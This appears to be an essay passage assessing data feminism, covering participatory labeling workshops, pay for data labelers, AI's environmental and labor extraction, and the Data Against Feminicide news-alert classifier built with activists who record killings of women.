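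Participants changed the list considerably. They asked for labels on photographs and on the passive constructions that Spanish-language newspapers use to excuse a killer. A Mexican group examined a report that repeatedly mentioned that the victim was an escort, while its description of the man changed from "client" to "banker". They proposed labels for how an article describes the perpetrator, since his status had risen as hers fell. In a group covering the Caribbean, one person had marked "several machete blows" in a Cuban article as sensational. Others pointed out that naming that weapon in a poor settlement also made its residents seem violent, and the first person suggested broadening the label for language that treats people as outsiders. A team working alone would probably have missed this. In one group, participants found six problems in an article that the organizers had labeled beforehand.

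### Why a single scheme failed

The researchers had hoped to make one labeling scheme for the whole world, because AI systems usually learn best from consistent labels, but problems arose at the first workshop. One example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. People also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, since countries document crimes differently. Published guidelines already conflict over whether to name the victim. Some newsrooms name her to honor her, but Korean media usually withhold her name to protect her family's privacy.

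The researchers therefore split the work by language. This worked fairly well in Spanish, because most participants came from Latin America and could compare countries that had much in common. English was harder because participants came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke it as a second language. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language coverage in her region was usually more progressive than Arabic coverage, so labeling only the English articles would give a false picture.

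The researchers aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a working agreement that a group negotiates for a particular purpose and place, consistent enough for a computer to use. Taking a majority vote instead could discard what a minority knows. Under tactical consensus, Latin American participants could agree on labels for Latin American news without claiming that those labels suit Korea.

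The idea is useful, although the agreement was less collective than the name suggests. The researchers analyzed the transcripts after each workshop and revised the scheme themselves. Most participants shared feminist commitments, as the paper acknowledges, so they agreed from the start that blaming a victim is wrong. People labeling political speech might not share such a basic starting point. The researchers also question whether consensus is always worth having, and suggest recording each labeler's reasons and confidence so that an AI system can learn from disagreements.

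In brainstorming sessions, participants came up with many tools, but they also worried that AI would make stories alike, remove the humanity from the writing and introduce falsehoods. One hoped that labeling articles would teach people so much about bad reporting that nobody would need the AI system. The researchers took this seriously and came to see the learning and the network as goals in themselves. In the feedback survey, participants gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their work. The paper does not report how many people answered, or any test of whether these labels produce a better AI system than labels from hired workers.

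### What the participants earned

The $60 payment covered a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop. The paper does not give the meeting's length, but if it lasted an hour, the pay was $20 an hour.

The 28 people who labeled alone did an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 labelings in total. Those who did the most work earned the least per article. Someone who labeled a single article received $40, while someone who labeled 60 received at most $190, or about $3.17 per article. The paper does not report how long an article took, but $3.17 would come to just under $13 an hour at 15 minutes per article and a little over $6 at half an hour. The researchers chose broad pay tiers because they did not want to reward only productivity, but the result resembles the problem that *Data Feminism* describes among care workers, whose commitment costs them money.

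It was still far more than Sama's workers earned. The workers said the lowest-paid among them made between 5 and 8 cents per passage. The tasks differed, since one news article could need many labels, but some of Sama's passages were well over 1,000 words long.

The researchers kept control of the money. They did not pay participants for the first workshop, partly because paying all 113 people who had registered would have been difficult. They promised to pay for the later labeling but did not say how much when it began. They considered asking participants about the rates but decided against it, reasoning that budgets and university rules left participants little real influence. That is a weak reason in a project about sharing power, since the researchers could have announced a fixed sum and asked participants how to divide it. Some payments arrived late because the universities were not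 set up to pay people in so many countries, and researchers had to advance some of the money. Most feedback about pay was positive, with participants expressing gratitude and even surprise at how the researchers had handled it and comparing it with other projects they had worked on. The researchers recognize that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

Participants gained real influence over the labels and the choice of articles, but much less over pay. The paper thanks them by name.

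### Whether the method could supply a large model

OpenAI needed tens of thousands of labeled passages for one filter. The study produced a few hundred labelings over several months, and some articles were probably labeled by more than one person, since two participants later offered to study where labelers had disagreed. Running separate workshops in Spanish and English doubled the organizers' work, and they had not decided whether they could manage one in Portuguese. A company would have to spend far more time and money to label data for a large language model this way.

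The method makes more sense for small systems built for one task, which D'Ignazio now favors, but it could also help to test large ones. A developer can give a large model a written label scheme and have it label thousands of articles, then find its mistakes using a few hundred articles that people have labeled carefully. The experts would spend their time writing the scheme and checking the results, where their knowledge is most useful. But workers who label data commercially would gain little, because a company could consult activists for a month and go on buying its other labels at the lowest price.

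### From visibility to bargaining power

The seventh principle of data feminism, "make labor visible", assumes that people will value work more once they can see it. The Kenyan case is discouraging. If Sama's workers were right about why the company dropped OpenAI, they lost their bonus, and some lost their jobs, because of publicity. In March 2026, three years after TIME's report on the ChatGPT labelers, Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, still found Kenyan workers doing underpaid AI work. Williams and Miceli conclude that visibility is not enough and that workers also need enforceable labor standards and a part in decisions.

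But publicity can help workers organize. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, TIME's Facebook investigation led to a lawsuit and a successful vote to unionize. Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where So recruited his landlords, have organized through Turkopticon. In *Turkopticon*, Irani describes how it began as software and became a workers' group.

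Klein and D'Ignazio favor collective remedies as well as making the work visible. Their 2024 paper praises the Worker Info Exchange, which pools data from ride-hailing drivers so that they can question the companies they work for. Labelers could pool their payslips and task counts in the same way. Sama and its workers disagreed about whether a shift meant 70 passages or 250, and shared records would give workers their own evidence to bargain with.

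The paper also celebrates the Hollywood strikes of 2023, in which writers and actors won limits on the use of AI to revise scripts and to imitate performers. Studios could not quickly replace a whole industry of organized writers and actors. Data labelers lack that advantage, since Meta could leave Sama, and a company that finds labelers in Nairobi too expensive can look for them in another country. Klein and D'Ignazio call for solidarity across class, race, gender and work sector, and for data labelers, solidarity across national borders would matter at least as much.

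## Tools built with activists who record killings of women

Low-paid labeling is one example of what D'Ignazio calls extraction, which means taking work, data or natural resources from people who get little of the benefit and have little say. As other examples, she and Klein write that developers train AI on people's words and pictures and that data centers use up water and electricity. Since about 2020 she has also helped build AI tools for activists who record feminicides. That project is a chance to see whether her own way of working avoids what she criticizes.

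### What AI takes from communities

Klein and D'Ignazio write that big technology companies steal the work they train AI on. "Steal" is a moral judgment here, since they also say they are waiting for guidelines on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Getty and The New York Times have sued AI companies, but a parent whose photos ended up in a training set has no legal department to bring such a case. This is one reason the collective consent that Klein and D'Ignazio favor could be useful.

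Their figure for Google's water use, 5.6 billion gallons, is out of date. They assign it to 2023, but the article they cite came out that year, so it probably belongs to 2022. Google used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and data centers accounted for most of the increase, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's electricity demand rose 37% and its greenhouse gas emissions 18%, the largest annual rise it has reported.

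Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says the company's water projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed. Google also says US data centers use less than 1% of the water Americans put on their lawns. Neither figure would reassure a town with a falling water table, because replenishing one river basin doesn't help another. But Klein and D'Ignazio's claim that the Global South bears most of the damage also needs better evidence, since a company-wide total doesn't show where the water came from. Emissions support the claim better, because they warm the whole planet, including countries that emitted little.

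### The danger of being counted

An agency may give no help to a group it has no record of, so leaving people out of datasets doesn't always protect them. Klein and D'Ignazio use the term "paradox of exposure" for the problem that the people who could gain most from being counted may also be the most endangered by it. In *Feminist Data Practices* (D'Ignazio, Klein and colleagues, 2021), a joint interview, Klein gave the example of data on undocumented immigrants. An agency can use the data to bring them services or money, but if another agency obtains it, that agency can use it to find and deport them.

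*Data Feminism* describes a dispute involving this danger. Princeton University's Eviction Lab, which was building a national database, asked the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a community group, for its records. The group asked how the lab would protect people's privacy and keep the data away from landlords. Instead of continuing the conversation, the lab bought lower-quality data from a real estate data broker. People from the group and its allies later wrote that community organizations had found three times as many evictions in California as the lab had.

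Matthew Desmond, who directs the lab, said it needed standardized data to compare cities. That is a good reason for a national study, although the lab acknowledged that it was undercounting California. The group's worry was also reasonable, given what screening companies do with eviction records.

### What co-liberation requires

Klein and D'Ignazio propose co-liberation as their answer to such disputes. More powerful and less powerful people work together to end an injustice that harms both groups, and the affected community leads. A programmer who joins is supposed to see the work as part of her own struggle, not as charity.

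Chapter 5 of the book, which MIT Press published in 2020, contrasts this with "data for good", the label for projects in which technical experts help nonprofits or governments. Such work can attract large funding, such as the $20 million that the organization DataKind received in 2019 from a fund that included money from the Rockefeller Foundation and Mastercard. Klein and D'Ignazio accept that these efforts have done some good, but they ask whose good is meant and who will maintain the database after the experts leave.

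Under co-liberation, members of the affected community lead the project, manage its money, and own and govern its data. They check the analysis against what they know from living in the community, because people can be missing from the numbers. Data scientists act as guides. When the project ends, the community should have the skills to keep its tools running, and its members should know and trust each other better.

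In one of the book's examples, passersby were stealing vegetables in 2013 from Groundwork Somerville, an urban farming nonprofit in Massachusetts. The nonprofit approached the designers Rahul and Emily Bhargava, who helped teenagers in its job program study figures on food prices and unused land. The teenagers turned their findings into a mural explaining what the farm was for.

The book's contrast is somewhat unfair because it compares an ideal with what other people actually do. By the book's own account, some data-for-good groups run data courses in underserved communities, which is one of the things co-liberation is supposed to add. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about any project, including D'Ignazio's.

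### Why activists count, and what they asked for

The United Nations estimated that 87,000 women were intentionally killed worldwide in 2017, nearly 60% of them by partners or relatives. Official figures on feminicide are often sparse, hard to obtain or disputed, so activists collect their own data. They search the news for killings, copy the details of each case into a spreadsheet and publish the results as maps, reports or databases. They use this counterdata to support families and press for policy changes. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022), in *Feminicide and counterdata production*, studied ten such projects in six countries and found that care, memory and justice were central to the work.

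The work is slow and distressing. Activists told D'Ignazio's team that reading article after article about the same killing was exhausting. D'Ignazio leads the team, called Data Against Feminicide, with Isadora Cruxên, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val, an activist who created Feminicidio Uruguay. Many activists already used Google Alerts, which emails people when a search term turns up in the news. The team and the activists designed a similar tool that would search more newspapers, discard more irrelevant stories and group reports of the same case.

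Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, explain how it works:

1. A group of activists chooses keywords, a region and a language.
2. Each day, the system collects matching stories from Media Cloud, an academic archive that follows more than 60,000 news sources, and from two commercial services.
3. A classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples, scores how likely each story is to be relevant. The system drops any story that scores below a threshold, normally 0.75.
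4. Other software picks out names, ages and dates, and the system uses headlines, dates and names to group stories that seem to be about one killing.
5. The activists receive an email with links, read the stories and decide which cases to record.

Women Count USA, which records killings of women across the United States, used very broad keywords that matched about 15,000 stories a day in Media Cloud, too many for anyone to read. The classifier passed only 0.94% of them, or roughly 140. The keywords for Mumalá, an Argentine group, matched about 800 stories a day, and the classifier passed 9%, or around 70.

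### Who labeled the examples, and who makes the decision

The first English and Spanish classifiers were each trained on about 400 hand-labeled articles. In its user guide, Data Against Feminicide writes that "we" determined which articles were about feminicide, which suggests that the project team did the labeling. The Spanish government's open data site, datos.gob.es, instead credits participants with training the algorithms and correcting their biases. Both accounts may be correct, but for different languages. The team later held labeling workshops with five Brazilian human rights organizations to build a Portuguese version, according to *Honorary Mention*, a page about the project from the arts organization Ars Electronica.

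The team could have let the software add cases to a database by itself, but activists objected. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, one reason was that no single definition of feminicide fits everywhere, so a program that applied one would get many cases wrong. The other was that activists saw recording cases as a way to honor each woman and keep her from being forgotten, and automating it would take that away.

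The team seems to have changed its mind about standardizing definitions of feminicide. *Feminicide & machine learning* (2020), an early paper on the project, listed standard definitions among the benefits of automation. D'Ignazio (2021) later told an international meeting on gender statistics that tools should support variation in how groups define feminicide. If the activists caused that change, they had more influence than a focus group usually does.

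### Results and gaps

By 2022, the team had helped 26 groups set up the alerts, and the system was processing about 100,000 stories a day. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA wrote that she had found 38 cases in a week, from sources she had never seen before. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, in Argentina, said the tool saved time and reduced the emotional burden. Pilot users made these comments to the people who built the tool, so they are probably generous, but newly discovered cases are fairly objective evidence.

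The standard English classifier worked well for groups that track all gender-related killings, but poorly for groups in the United States that track killings of Black women, Indigenous women or trans people. News articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans victims, so the classifier has little information for identifying these cases. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) criticize research that corrects bias only after someone has built a flawed system, but their collaborators also had to make some corrections after the classifier was built.

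The team made new datasets and combined classifiers. To find women killed by police, for instance, one model identifies stories about police violence, and a second, trained only on such stories, separates feminicides from other deaths. In early tests, the specialized models returned a much higher share of relevant stories.

Bhargava and colleagues do not report how many killings the system misses, which matters more to people trying to record every case. Improving the classifier would not help it find killings that no newspaper covered. The system also can't collect stories from some Black and Indigenous news outlets, which publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDF files. As a result, the tool is least useful to the activists who most need help finding cases.

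Klein and D'Ignazio wrote in 2024 that the tool had seen "impressive uptake" around the world. In her undated MIT interview, D'Ignazio mentions a network of more than 180 groups, so 26 would be about one in seven. That is a small share, but good for academic software, which often has no outside users. The alerts have since added Portuguese and, through work with Femicide Count Kenya, Swahili. The undated user guide warns that they may perform badly outside the regions whose news they were trained on. In November 2025 GCHR, a human rights organization, still recommended the project in *Data Against Feminicide*. Neither the guide nor GCHR's document gives a number of users, so it is uncertain how widely activists use the alerts in 2026.

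### The project against its own list

The project does well where the work depends on the activists' knowledge, and less well on money and equipment.

| What co-liberation requires | What Data Against Feminicide does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people lead | Activists shaped the problem and the design, but four organizers set the overall vision, one of them an activist who records feminicides | Partly met |
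| They manage the money | Supporters include the US National Science Foundation, two universities and an open data organization; there is no sign that activist groups control the budget | Apparently not met |
| They own the data | Each group keeps its own record of killings, but the research team owns the servers | Met for the records only |
| They check the analysis | Activists read the stories and decide what counts | Met |
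| Data scientists act as guides | The team built the tool around the way activists already worked | Mostly met |
| Skills remain | Groups can write their own searches, but they depend on the team to train models and fix faults | Partly met |
| Ties remain | Users have WhatsApp groups, and meetings have drawn people from more than 35 countries | Met |

The groups' dependence on the team has already caused them problems. Media Cloud had serious technical trouble in late 2021 and early 2022, and the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months. Many users stopped using them. At least one component of the software is open source, but activists could not have used it to repair Media Cloud. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the project in universities raises long-term questions about who owns and governs it.

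Activists wanted the tool because they already had too much to do, so handing them the servers might not help. A council of activist groups could instead hold the budget and hire the engineers. This would give activists control without the maintenance work and come closer to co-liberation.

The project also raises questions about consent, because its software downloads the full text of news stories and Bhargava and colleagues do not mention asking publishers or victims' families for permission. This is much less extractive than training a commercial chatbot on the same articles, since the emails send readers back to the newspaper and nobody makes a profit. But a victim's family has no more say than it would with a large company.

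### Public technology that lasts

In the MIT interview, D'Ignazio asked how to create technology that "serves interests other than wealth extraction". She said academic researchers have an incentive to build novel "little doodads" and throw them away. The Media Cloud failure supports her view that someone needs to maintain and expand the useful ones.

As a solution, she proposes digital public infrastructure, a term from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. Klein and D'Ignazio compare it to roads, parks and schools. Communities would suggest ideas, a public process would settle the design, and taxes would pay for construction and upkeep. For the alerts, this might mean a permanent public news archive that no longer depended on research grants.

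Public money would bring these activists both benefits and risks. They count killings because governments have failed to, and many of them blame the state for letting killers go unpunished. A government that dislikes their figures could cut the funding, and if it also stored their records, it could see whom they were talking to. A news archive is therefore better suited to public ownership than the activists' own databases.

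The Indigenous-led Māori speech-to-text system may be more likely to last than a commercial one, because a community that wants its grandchildren to speak the language has a strong reason to maintain the system even if a company might ignore a language with few paying customers. The project meets the demand for leadership, but Klein and D'Ignazio do not explain who owns the recordings or who pays. Ownership matters because a company could use recordings that help people learn the language to sell products in it.

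### When participation fails

Critics speak of participation-washing when an organization consults people for show and keeps the decisions to itself. Klein and D'Ignazio take this danger seriously, citing Mona Sloane and colleagues' warning that "participation is not a design fix for machine learning" and that it can be token, extractive, short of resources or too late to change anything. Data Against Feminicide avoided the last problem by involving activists before settling on a design. Bhargava and colleagues do not report whether the activists were paid for their time.

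Most such partnerships seem to go worse. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organizations and government services about 14 "AI for social good" projects in fields such as health, farming and humanitarian aid. These organizations had partnered with universities, companies and fellowship programs. Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two projects had been put to use. Funders' and technical teams' priorities often displaced the organizations' own goals, even though the organizations' staff had contributed ideas and labor. The staff still believed in the projects' potential.

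D'Ignazio is one of the study's five authors, and the study uses the *Data Feminism* framework and recommends co-liberation, so it is not independent support for her views. The sample is small, and some of the projects were still running, so more may have reached users later. But the interviewees asked for some of the same changes that the book recommends. They wanted to be involved before anyone chose the project, to lead it jointly and to learn technical skills. Brookings, a research organization with no part in D'Ignazio's project, also observes that researchers and funders usually control the questions and the budget.

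Every project that Lin and colleagues examined had a community partner, but most had not produced anything in use. Having a partner is evidently not enough, which also complicates the contrast Klein and D'Ignazio draw in the 2024 paper between the feminicide classifier and the many AI tools that developers built without consultation and nobody uses. D'Ignazio pointed to a likely cause of the projects' poor results in the 2021 interview, when she said that funders prefer to pay for products and often won't pay for the time it takes to build trust.

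Activists could help design the feminicide classifier because 400 labeled articles were enough to train it. They have less influence over a large language model, because its developer makes the important choices before any small group sees it. Klein and D'Ignazio offer a study led by Maria Antoniak as a way forward. Her team asked pregnant people and healthcare providers what they hoped for and feared from a chatbot about pregnancy, and drew up a set of values before anyone built one. The values came early enough to influence the design, but a company that later builds such a chatbot can ignore them unless people outside it can enforce them through a contract, a law or control of the funding.

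People within a community also disagree. The alerts mostly avoid this problem because each group chooses its own searches, so a group that counts killings by police need not persuade one that doesn't. Shared decisions are harder. In the 2021 interview, D'Ignazio said that a project that can't include everyone should include the people who are most affected and have the most to lose. Her rule doesn't settle who speaks for those people. For example, a murdered woman's mother may want privacy, while the activist who recorded the killing may want the public to know the woman's name.
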